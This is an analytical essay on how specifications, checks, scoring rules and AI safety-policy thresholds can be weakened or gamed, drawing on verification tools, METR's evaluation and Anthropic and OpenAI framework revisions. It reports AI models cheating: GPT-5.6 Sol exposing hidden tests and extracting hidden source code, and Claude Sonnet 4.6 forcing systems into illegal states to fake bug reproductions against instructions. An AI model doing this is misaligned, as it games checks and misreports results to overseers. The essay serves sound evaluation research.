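About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted every good example also accepted a bad one. The test setup may be partly responsible. Before submitting, the models could try their specifications on three good examples, which could show that a specification was too strong but not that it was too weak.

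A model that can solve a problem can't always specify it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could solve 153 of the 187 problems it had specified wrongly when asked to write Python instead. It was also an unreliable judge of its own specifications, calling 49 of 191 wrong ones correct. The examples can miss errors too, but they don't depend on the model's opinion of its own specification.

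### Checks for vacuity

Collecting good examples that a specification should reject takes work, but an evaluator can detect some vacuous specifications without them. The idea comes from model checking, in which a program explores every state that a model of a system can reach. The rule "every request eventually gets an answer" holds in a system that never receives a request, but that would not count as a success. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) traces the study of such vacuity to work by Beer and co-authors in 2001. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended vacuity checks to a wider class of rules about how systems behave over time.

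Such a check replaces part of the rule with something impossible. If the system also satisfies "every request leads to a contradiction", it never receives a request, so the original rule has not tested how it responds to one.

*KAPILOT* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to specifications that language models write for Rust functions. After a function passes verification, the KaPilot tool adds the postcondition "false" and runs the verifier again. No output satisfies "false", so verification should fail. If it succeeds, the function never reaches the postcondition, usually because the preconditions contradict each other.

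In the sorting example, this check would catch the precondition "fewer than zero elements". It wouldn't catch "the list is empty", because an empty list satisfies that precondition and the function then fails the postcondition "false", as it should. It also wouldn't catch the weak postcondition "in order". In Wang and colleagues' own evaluation, KaPilot with GPT-5 produced specifications that passed verification for 48 of 54 functions, but when two of the researchers compared these with specifications by human experts, they judged only 31 to be at least as good.

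Checks that involve no formal proof can be vacuous too. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a bookkeeping task in which an agent had to correct a ledger. The check required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so the agent could have passed by deleting every transaction. The repaired check also requires the original transactions to remain in the ledger, much as the sorting specification requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input.

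Another of their checks was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to the case-law series on its own reference list. It therefore missed an invented case from an unlisted series and passed the document.

### Deliberately broken programs

A more demanding test is to break a correct program on purpose and see whether the specification rejects it. For sorting, one broken version might return the input unchanged, another drop repeated numbers, and a third return an empty list. A specification that requires only that the output be in order would reject only the first.

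Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the checks in their own catalogue of 69 automated tasks by damaging finished work in ways chosen without looking at the checks. They found 47 faulty checks that had already passed review. After they repaired these, the checks rejected all 209 damaged results. The usual calculation would put the false acceptance rate below about 2%, but they had used the same damaged results to make the repairs. When they left the checks unchanged and damaged the work in new ways, the checks accepted 23.3% of the new damaged results.

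The 2% limit therefore applied only to kinds of damage the checks had already been tested on. Anyone revising a specification should hold back some broken programs until after the last repair. These should include new kinds of fault, because more examples of the old kinds would give the same false reassurance.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) makes this test a condition for releasing software. Soni writes the acceptance tests for each new feature of an agent system before the feature itself. Each formally checked safety rule comes with broken models of the system that the checker must reject. One rule is that the agent can't act without a valid permission token. The checker confirmed this and two related rules in all 291 states of a small model. In three broken versions, it found violations after 4, 5 and 8 steps. If a later change stops the checker from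 catching these violations, the release fails.

Soni also replays recorded runs to see whether they fit the model. The model accepted a million synthetic legal runs and rejected a handmade illegal one. Synthetic runs are weak evidence that the model matches the real software. Both Soni and Bhardwaj et al. report on their own systems, but the broken models and damaged results at least give outsiders something to rerun.

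A revised specification must accept known good programs, preferably ones that work in different ways, as well as reject broken ones. Broken programs alone can't reveal that a specification is too strong, since the postcondition "false" rejects them all. For sorting, the good programs might be two different algorithms run on lists with repeated numbers. A specification that requires strictly increasing output would reject both.

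### Comparing old and new strength

A revised specification is at least as strong as the old one if every program that satisfies the new one also satisfies the old one. Strengthening the postcondition makes a specification stronger, while strengthening the precondition makes it weaker because the program has fewer inputs to handle. No algorithm can compare every pair of specifications this way, but a proof checker often can for simple ones.

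Changes that weaken a specification in some respect need the most evidence, because only they can allow a program that failed the old version to pass the new one. A reviser who makes such a change should list the behaviour that the new version allows and the old one didn't, and justify allowing it.

KaPilot combines candidate specifications based on their strength. Suppose one candidate covers all lists but requires only that the output be in order. Another covers only non-empty lists but also requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. KaPilot would combine the broader precondition with the stricter postcondition, making a specification stronger than either candidate, and use the verifier to check whether the function satisfies it.

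KaPilot keeps only specifications that the existing code satisfies. When verification fails, it sends the error to the language model to repair the specification. That makes sense for well-tested library functions, which are probably correct. But if the function has a bug, the model may weaken a correct specification until the buggy code passes. KaPilot checks before verification that the specification covers the documented safety requirements, but a language model makes that judgement.

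### When a proof fails

When a program fails verification, the program or the specification may be wrong. The checker may also have run out of time, which proves nothing either way. For large systems, model checkers usually work on a simplified model of the code, so the failure may come from behaviour that the model allows but the code doesn't.

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tries to work out which of these is at fault. Its coding agents read a system's code, documentation, bug reports and revision history, and use them to write a model of the system in TLA+, a language for formal specifications. The agents also write invariants, which are properties that must hold in every state the system can reach.

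The agents then add recording commands to the real code, run it, and check whether the model can reproduce each recorded run. If it can't, either the model or the recording is wrong, because the run really happened. This check alone would reward agents for making the model too permissive, since a model that allows any behavior fits every recording.

Specula therefore also uses a model checker to look for reachable states that violate an invariant. Cheng and colleagues give an example from Kudu's version of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a log consistent across several servers. An agent made the model fit a recording by having a server overwrite the end of its log whenever new entries arrived. But in the changed model, a delayed message could erase an entry that the servers had already committed, and the model checker found this violation. The correct repair was to overwrite entries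 only if they conflicted with the new ones.

When the model checker finds a violation, it also gives the sequence of steps that leads there. An agent tries to make the real system follow the same steps, mainly by controlling the timing of events. It may not put the system directly into a forbidden state. The result points to what needs changing:

| What happens | Likely fault | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
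| The model can't reproduce a recorded run | The model or the recording | Whichever is wrong |
| The real system can't follow the steps to a violation | The model, unless the timing is too hard to control | The model |
| The real system follows the steps and loses data, crashes or hangs | The code | The code |
| The real system follows the steps but nothing bad happens | The invariant may be too strong, or another part of the system may hide the fault | The invariant, but only with evidence of what the developers intended |

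Cheng and colleagues applied Specula to 48 open-source systems. The agents had to revise the model in all 48, the invariants in 36 and the recording commands in 33. Of the violations the agents tried to reproduce, 47.5% were real bugs. The agents dismissed another 48.8% using evidence from the system, and corrected the model or the invariant. They left most of the rest for users to decide. Treating every violation as a bug in the code would have made about half of the reports false alarms, while always revising the model or the invariant would have dismissed every real bug.

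The procedure can still miss bugs. An agent may mistake a real bug for an error in the model and change the model so that the bad state is no longer reachable. Cheng and colleagues expect the recorded runs to expose this mistake, because the real system can reach a state that the model now excludes. But the recordings expose it only if one of them includes that state. Specula found a deadlock that had been in GCC's libgomp, a library for parallel programs, for at least five years because it needs very unusual timing. Ordinary recordings would probably not contain it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that differences between model and code can leave bugs undetected. Planting known timing bugs would help estimate how many Specula misses.

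The agent that reproduces a violation can also cheat. With a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs in five systems reached the agent. It correctly abandoned 33, but in the other six cases it forced the system into an illegal state, against its instructions, and so "reproduced" a bug that didn't exist. Cheng and colleagues saw no such cheating with Claude Opus 4.8. A separate program that checks for forbidden shortcuts would be safer than relying on the agent to follow its instructions.

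### An invariant revised four times

Agents fixed 91.3% of the errors in models and invariants in one round, and no error took more than four. The error that took four rounds was in SONiC, an operating system for network switches. An agent had written the invariant that a link's two gateways are never both on standby. The model checker found a state in which both were, but this was a legitimate part of the handover between them. The agent revised the invariant to allow it, and the model checker found another legitimate exception. One of the exceptions was a degraded mode in which neither gateway could take over. After four counterexamples, the agent reached an invariant that Cheng and colleagues consider correct.

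This looks much like deleting the test items that a system failed, because each revision allowed a state that had just violated the invariant. If the agent had kept doing this after every violation, the final invariant would have allowed everything the system could do.

An exception is justified if there is evidence for it other than the violation itself, such as a design document that describes the handover. Specula requires agents to give such evidence. The final invariant must also still rule out some behavior. An evaluator could introduce a fault that leaves both gateways on standby during normal operation, even though one is healthy, and check that the invariant rejects it. Specula found a bug in this part of SONiC, a missing startup case that can leave a link stuck, but Cheng and colleagues don't say whether this invariant exposed it.

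### Can code provide evidence against itself?

Specula's agents cited code or its comments as a source for 87% of the invariants, and documentation or research literature for only 20% (an invariant could have several sources). Inferring a rule from code and then reporting that the same code breaks it may seem circular.

But one part of the code can contradict another. libgomp has two ways to wake a waiting thread when work remains. One marks the work as pending and the other doesn't, so the thread can go back to sleep and cause the deadlock. In part of SONiC, the code that sets up a group of components notifies everything that depends on the group, but the code that shuts the group down doesn't. In both cases, an agent can infer the rule from one part of the code and find the violation in another.

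This method can't find a mistake that is repeated everywhere in the code. If neither the setup nor the shutdown code in SONiC notified anything, an agent reading the code would have no reason to think that notifications were needed. Wang and colleagues therefore don't show KaPilot's specification writer the code of the function it is specifying. The specification writer works mainly from the documentation, which can include requirements that the code doesn't meet. But documentation can be incomplete or out of date.

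Sometimes code differs from the textbook on purpose. In standard Raft, an entry counts as committed only after a majority of servers have saved it to permanent storage. MongoDB can be configured to count an entry as committed once a majority hold it in memory, which is faster but less safe. This would be a bug under the textbook rule, but Specula found in the revision history that the developers had chosen this behaviour, and wrote a weaker invariant. An agent that assumed all of the code's behaviour was intended would never find any bugs. The revision history is better evidence of intent than the code's current behaviour because it shows that the developers made a deliberate choice.

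Cheng and colleagues say that Specula has no false positives because it reproduces each bug it finds in the real code. Reproduction shows that a behaviour can happen, but not that it is wrong. Data loss or a deadlock is almost certainly wrong, while other cases depend on what the developers intended. Of the 249 bugs Specula found, the researchers had reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68. That is good evidence for most of the reported bugs, but it doesn't cover the other 160.

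### Protecting the specification from later changes

Someone can later weaken a specification that passes all these tests by removing a rule from it. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system that keeps a software project's requirements, design and rules in one file and checks every proposed change against the rules, including changes to the rules themselves.

To test this protection, Gorinevski tried to remove each of 49 elements from a trial file. The system blocked 32 removals. It protected all 23 of the components, design elements and links between requirements and design, and 9 of the 11 requirements. It didn't protect any of the five connectors between components or any of the ten rules. Gorinevski then added a rule to protect connectors. He says the ten rules were unprotected because the trial file lacked the locks that the working version uses, but he doesn't explain why two requirements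 were unprotected.

The removal test takes little effort to run and repeat, but it detects only missing elements. In the sorting example, someone could weaken the postcondition from "in order, and a rearrangement of the input" to "in order", and a check that a postcondition exists would still pass. Replacing each element with a weaker version would be a better test.

Nidus's locks prevent anyone from removing or weakening a rule, which protects good rules but also makes wrong ones permanent. If SONiC's developers had locked the original gateway rule, they could not have revised it to allow a normal handover. Locks are therefore best for thoroughly tested rules. A project can leave other rules open to revision, but require that someone who did not write the failing code approve any change that weakens one. The approver should see the counterexample, the evidence that the behaviour is intended,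 and how the old and new rules treat the stored good and broken programs.

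## Changing scoring rules and thresholds after results are known

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, and in June published three 50% time horizons for it: 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with cheating left out of the data, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. All three come from the same runs, with the same tasks, harness and specification, and only the scoring rule differed. People can change a scoring rule without new runs and after seeing every result. The same is true of pass marks, and of what a developer promises to do if a model reaches them.

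### Three ways to count a cheating run

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, Sol hid code that revealed the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness.

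Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It cheats on five attempts. Of the other five, it succeeds on two and fails on three. The last column uses METR's formula with a slope of 1, which gives h = t × P/(1 − P).

| Cheating runs count as | Successes | Success rate P | Time horizon h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 of 10 | 20% | 4 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 2 of 5 | 40% | 10.7 hours |
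| Successes | 7 of 10 | 70% | 37.3 hours |

The first rule assumes that without cheating the model would have failed every time, and the last assumes it would have succeeded every time. Discarding the runs where it cheated assumes it would have done as well in them as in its honest runs, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is hard.

Before it tested Sol, METR already had a standard rule of marking cheating as failure. Under that rule, Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. But the rule applies only to cheating that METR detects. If the evaluators in the example miss one of the five cheats, that run counts as a success, and the horizon rises from 4 hours to 6.9. METR also believes that prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats.

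The other two figures are even less certain. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval spans 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the highest figure is nearly seven working weeks. But only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

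Setting the rule in advance kept METR from choosing the figure it preferred, but the rule isn't necessarily the cautious one. Counting cheating as failure hurts the developer in a ranking of models, but in a safety evaluation a short time horizon is reassuring, and a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly will look less capable than it is.

METR concluded that Sol does not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, although METR writes that OpenAI's review changed none of the conclusions.

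### Anthropic's promise to pause

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. The convenient verdict for the developer is that a model is not capable enough to need them. The developer can get that verdict by raising the capability threshold. It can also keep the threshold and reduce what it must do when a model crosses it.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, makes a much narrower promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the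 pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then wait until its own safeguards were as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, or if the evidence about competitors is unclear. Anthropic considers the first case likely enough to prepare for. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

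In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) adds that capability thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. More powerful models are available by the time laboratory trials finish. A single company may also be unable to build some of the stricter safeguards. Anthropic says it could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but that doing so would have undermined the policy's intent.

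The policy's history partly supports this case. People who set thresholds before they understand a danger will get some of them wrong. The 2023 version called for stricter safeguards once an AI system reached a certain level of autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and keep itself running. In October 2024 Anthropic made that level a prompt for further testing instead, because it no longer believed that the level called for stricter safeguards.

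But several revisions came shortly before or after the old wording became inconvenient. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security, the stricter of the two levels it had defined in detail, must withstand. It first put ASL-3 into effect that same month. Version 3.0 of the policy came two weeks after Anthropic wrote, in discussing Claude Opus 4.6, that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research.

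Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with one for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings. Anthropic believes that several of its earlier models would cross the new threshold, but crossing it has less definite consequences than crossing the old one did. The old policy required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the main risks of misaligned models. Now it must describe capabilities, monitoring and risk in a regular report, and it "expects" to be able to make a strong case that its models won't commit such sabotage.

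Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The trust cannot veto a change, so the board that approves a new threshold is also responsible for the business the threshold restricts.

### Two thresholds reworded in 2026

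On 26 May 2026, in version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for helping to make novel chemical and biological weapons. Two weeks later it released Mythos 5, along with Fable 5, a version of the same model with safeguards for general use.

| | Before version 3.3 | From version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help threat actors | Substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier |
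| Whom it helps | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Possible harm | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the new CB-2 threshold a clarification of what the company had always meant. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* quotes Anthropic's reasoning that the arguments that past models did not cross the old threshold also show that they don't cross the new one. But that would also be true if the threshold had simply become harder to reach. To show that the meaning was unchanged, Anthropic would also have to argue that any model that crossed the old threshold would cross the new one.

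Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is "strictly harder" to pass and that the change weakens the policy. That isn't quite right, because the new wording requires less harm. A model that replaced a leading specialist in making a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. Still, his objection holds for the requirement that mattered most for Mythos 5.

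Anthropic found that Mythos 5 can probably speed up novel weapons work by well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success. That sounds very much like significant help, so the verdict under the old wording might have depended on how much harm the weapons could do. Anthropic judged that the model falls short under the new wording because it can't replace most kinds of world-class expertise, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

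The strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the six teams had a specialist in plant disease, but two teams without a specialist took the top two places. If specialist knowledge made no difference, teams without a specialist would take the top two places one time in five. The result is therefore consistent with the model having made up for the missing expertise, but six teams are too few to show that it did. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

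The verdict that the model fell short of the threshold had a limited effect on the release. Anthropic still added classifiers to Fable 5 that block frontier biology research, and it restricted Mythos 5's biological capabilities to vetted users. These measures are close to the policy's main requirement for a model that does cross the threshold, which is to extend the existing protections to more kinds of use. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the threshold, again "with some uncertainty".

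Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed twice since February. Version 3.0 of the policy set it at a model that could compress two years of the progress made between 2018 and 2024 into one year. In April, version 3.1 specified that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Anthropic said on its website that the change did not significantly affect the substance, while the policy's changelog refers to "some substantive changes".

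Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI. The pace must be double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI.

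Suppose an index of AI capability rose by 8 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and by 12 a year in the fastest sustained period before AI helped much with research. If it now rises by 16 points a year because of AI, it gains in one year what took two years from 2018 to 2024, and the February wording is arguably met. The July wording requires 24 points a year, twice the fastest earlier rate. If progress would have slowed to 5 points a year without AI but stays at 12 with it, AI has more than doubled the pace, but the July threshold still isn't met. Anthropic deliberately excluded this case because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady trend gives no particular reason to expect.

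This definition also determines which models count as "highly capable", so with a higher threshold, the promised delays and the requirement for outside review of heavily redacted risk reports take effect later. The higher threshold probably hasn't changed a verdict yet. Later in July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5, which it had already placed below the threshold under the April wording.

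### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI made its requirements depend on competitors earlier than Anthropic did. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, replaced the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's.

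Outsiders can easily check only one of these conditions, the public acknowledgement. OpenAI judges the others itself, and it doesn't say how far it might lower its requirements. A developer has a reason to want such a clause, since holding back a product may prevent little harm if a competitor already sells something equally dangerous. But if two developers have such clauses, each can lower its safeguards in response to the other.

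Fortune (2025) reports criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to make it voluntary to test whether models could spread disinformation. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Requiring a risk to be measurable allows a definite test for a threshold, but it also excludes any danger that nobody knows how to measure yet.

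The next day, OpenAI released its o3 model, which it judged to be below the framework's High level in every category. The timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI revised the framework to suit o3. OpenAI's staff and leadership run the process for changing the framework, and a board committee oversees it.

### Raising the standard after a system meets it

Four months earlier, an early version of o3 had set off the opposite kind of dispute. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced a benchmark of small coloured-grid puzzles to measure a human-like form of general intelligence. AI systems did badly on it for years. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% within the benchmark's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a breakthrough, but he wrote that passing the benchmark was not the same as general intelligence and that he didn't think o3 had it. A harder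 version, ARC-AGI-2, was already in preparation.

People who had accepted the benchmark's stated purpose could reasonably complain that the standard had changed. If its makers write a harder test whenever a system passes the last one, no system can succeed.

However, Chollet also noted that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He predicted from early data that it might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person could score over 95% without training. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 3%. This was an imperfect test of the prediction, because that version was also weaker than the earlier one on the original puzzles, scoring 53% at its medium setting. The prediction about people was less accurate. At least two people solved each task, but the average score among those tested was only about 60%.

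Chollet also said that the process would end, and general intelligence would have arrived, when nobody could think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This could happen, but the criterion has no deadline and depends on how hard people look for such tasks. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 later followed the same pattern, starting near zero and rising steeply within six months.

### Lakatos's test

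The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a way to assess such revisions. He observed that scientists rarely give up a central theory because of one bad result. They protect it by changing an auxiliary assumption, as Adams and Le Verrier did when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. Lakatos called a series of such changes progressive if it predicts new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if each change only accommodates already known facts.

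Le Verrier later tried the same approach with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from predictions. He proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun, but astronomers looked for it and never found it. Both revisions added an unseen planet and made a prediction that could fail, and astronomers could tell which was right only by searching.

Chollet's revision passes this test fairly well. A developer's claim that 270 hours is Sol's true horizon could also pass, because it implies that Sol would still solve most of the tasks it cheated on if METR closed the loopholes. The 11.3-hour figure implies that Sol would fail those tasks, and METR would have to rerun them to find out.

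The new weapons threshold is only partly testable. It rests on the factual claim that a shortage of leading specialists is the main barrier to novel weapons. If that is true, a team that gets a lot of help from a model, but not enough to replace a specialist, should still be far from a workable design. Researchers could test this on harmless problems like the crop disease. But the threshold doesn't specify how well generalist teams must do for a model to count as a substitute for a specialist, so Anthropic had to decide how much the exercise mattered after seeing the result. The longer interval between evaluations is easier to check. Anthropic gave better evaluations as the reason for it, which will prove wrong if later rounds are no more thorough than the late one.

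Lakatos's test has two limits here. First, he set no deadline for a prediction to succeed, and Paul Feyerabend argued that without one, nobody can say when it is time to give up. A developer who revises a threshold should therefore give a prediction and a date by which it should succeed. Second, the test was designed for theories, and a safety framework consists partly of promises. Even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would do more harm than good, people who relied on its earlier promise have lost what it gave them, and a successful prediction wouldn't restore it.

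### What the safeguards cost

The best-known evidence for fixing rules in advance comes from medicine. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large, publicly funded American heart trials published before and after 2000, when researchers began to register their main outcome publicly in advance. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 later ones. Other things also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole difference. But researchers who can choose their outcome after seeing the data have more chances to find a benefit.

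Evaluators of AI systems can register the pass mark, the treatment of cheating, the method for detecting it, and what to do if a rule leaves too little data. METR's case shows why the last two matter. Registration also has drawbacks. When Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, it said that fixed tests may miss new risks and that the most accurate tests change often. A partial solution is to allow dated changes until a model's first results come in. Evaluators could still add tests after that if they labelled them as later additions.

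Reporting results under both the old and new rules takes little extra work, because it usually requires no new runs. METR published all three of its figures, so readers can see how much the result depends on the rule. Anthropic could likewise have judged Mythos 5 under both versions of the weapons threshold, which would have taken more expert judgement but no new experiments. But people will quote whichever verdict suits them, so the developer should say beforehand which one is binding.

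A developer can also delay when a revision takes effect. If version 3.3 had taken effect 90 days after publication, the old wording would have applied until 24 August. The old threshold would have applied to Mythos 5 in June, and the new one to Mythos 5.1 in September. But a delay also keeps a mistaken threshold in force for three months, which could be dangerous if it is too lax, so stricter rules should apply at once and only looser ones should wait. When a revision is stricter in one respect and looser in another, as this one is, a model that crosses either version could count as over the threshold during the delay.

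Approval by someone without a stake is harder to arrange. Anthropic has moved some way towards it. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers. Anthropic could give the Trust the same power over changes to thresholds. But independent approvers usually know less about the models than staff do and depend on the company for information. If they see confidential material, they may be unable to publish all their reasons. Slow approval could also delay an urgent correction.

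They would also need a say in how the company interprets the rules, because a new interpretation can have the same effect as a new rule. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly deploys" a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, but it doesn't define "publicly deploys". Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its launch partners weeks before publishing the discussion. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this early access already counted as public deployment, since the partners' products reach most of the internet. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, decides such questions.

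## How repeated revision weakens a fixed check

A check can become less reliable with repeated use even if the company never changes its labels, thresholds or rules. If the company tests one new judge on 200 blind labels, the score is a fair estimate of the judge's accuracy. But if it tests 50 judges on the same labels and keeps the best, that judge's score tends to be too high, even if nobody has seen the labels.

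### The best of fifty judges

Suppose a company tries 50 versions of an automated judge, all truly 80% accurate, and scores each one against 200 labels. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent scores lies about 2.2 standard errors above the average, so the top-scoring version should score about 86%, and its apparent six-point improvement would be due to chance.

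The expected top score rises slowly with the number of versions, from about 84% for 10 versions to 87% for 200 and 89% for 1,000. Adding labels reduces the excess more than testing fewer versions does. With 2,000 labels, the best of 50 versions would score about 82%. The excess is also smaller if the judges make similar mistakes, as versions built on one language model usually do. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the expected excess halves to about three points.

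Choosing the top-scoring version can also miss a real improvement. If one version is truly 84% accurate and the other 49 are 80% accurate, the better one gets the top score only about one time in five.

A reserve set, made up of labels the company has not used in any revision decision, shows how much of the winner's lead was luck. On 200 such labels, the winner should score about 80%, and it would reach 86% only about 2% of the time. If the company is disappointed, writes 50 more versions and tests them on the same set, the results influence which version it keeps, so the set is no longer a reserve.

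*Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) describes a careful use of a reserve. An AI system revised a robot agent's code for 15 rounds, and each decision to accept a revision depended on results from 22 tasks, each run from five starting conditions. The researchers froze every saved version before running them all from ten other starting conditions per task, so these 220 runs per version could not have influenced any revision. The runs would stop being a reserve if someone used them to pick the best of the 15 rounds.

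### When each attempt learns from the last

A company can weaken a fixed check more if it sees each score before it writes the next version. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards that shows why.

Suppose the attack targets 200 hidden accept-or-reject labels. It starts with 50 judges that accept or reject each patch at random. About 25 of them match more than half of the labels by luck, and those 25 score 52.8% on average. The attacker then submits a judge that takes their majority vote. Each vote is slightly more likely than not to match the label, and the majority amplifies this advantage, so the combined judge scores about 61% on the hidden labels, although it would score 50% on new ones.

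With 200 coin-tossing judges, the combined judge scores about 71%, compared with about 60% for the best single judge. In general, with k submissions and n labels, the excess from combining judges grows as √(k/n), while the excess from picking the best one grows only as √((log k)/n). Merging prompts that happened to score well has much the same effect, although no developer would submit coin tosses.

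Confirming findings on holdout data, an ordinary precaution, can also weaken the holdout as a check. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and 10,000 attributes. The labels were random, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% accuracy on new cases. The analyst kept only the attributes that were related to the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout cases because the analyst had already used those cases to choose its attributes.

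The textbook solution is to collect new data for every question. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, an earlier paper by the same group (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), calculates how many cases are needed if the data are reused instead. If an analyst fixes all questions in advance, the number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions. If each question may depend on earlier answers, and the answers are exact averages, it can grow in proportion to the number of questions. Adding random noise to every answer reduces this to roughly the square root of the number of questions. Going from 10 questions to 1,000 therefore multiplies the cases needed by 3 with fixed questions, by as much as 100 with adaptive questions and exact answers, and by roughly 10 with adaptive questions and noisy answers.

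The 2015 paper offers a program called Thresholdout that answers questions about the holdout set while revealing little about it. The analyst asks, for example, how accurate a classifier is. The program compares the accuracy on the training data with the accuracy on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, and the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering. (The threshold is noisy too, so that the analyst can't work out the exact difference.)

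The program can answer a very large number of questions this way, because only the answers that expose overfitting use up the budget. In the simulation with random labels, it kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout set. The accuracy it reported could still be off by up to the threshold of four points.

### How the Ladder works

Blum and Hardt propose a simpler rule for leaderboards. The program stores the best score so far and a step size. If a new submission beats the stored score by more than the step size, the program rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of the step size, then stores and displays it. Otherwise it displays the stored score again.

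Suppose the stored score is 80% and the step is five points. The company submits judges that score 82%, 79%, 86%, 88% and 91%. The program displays 80%, 80%, 85%, 85% and 90%. The company can't tell that the first judge did better than the second, so it can't combine small lucky gains.

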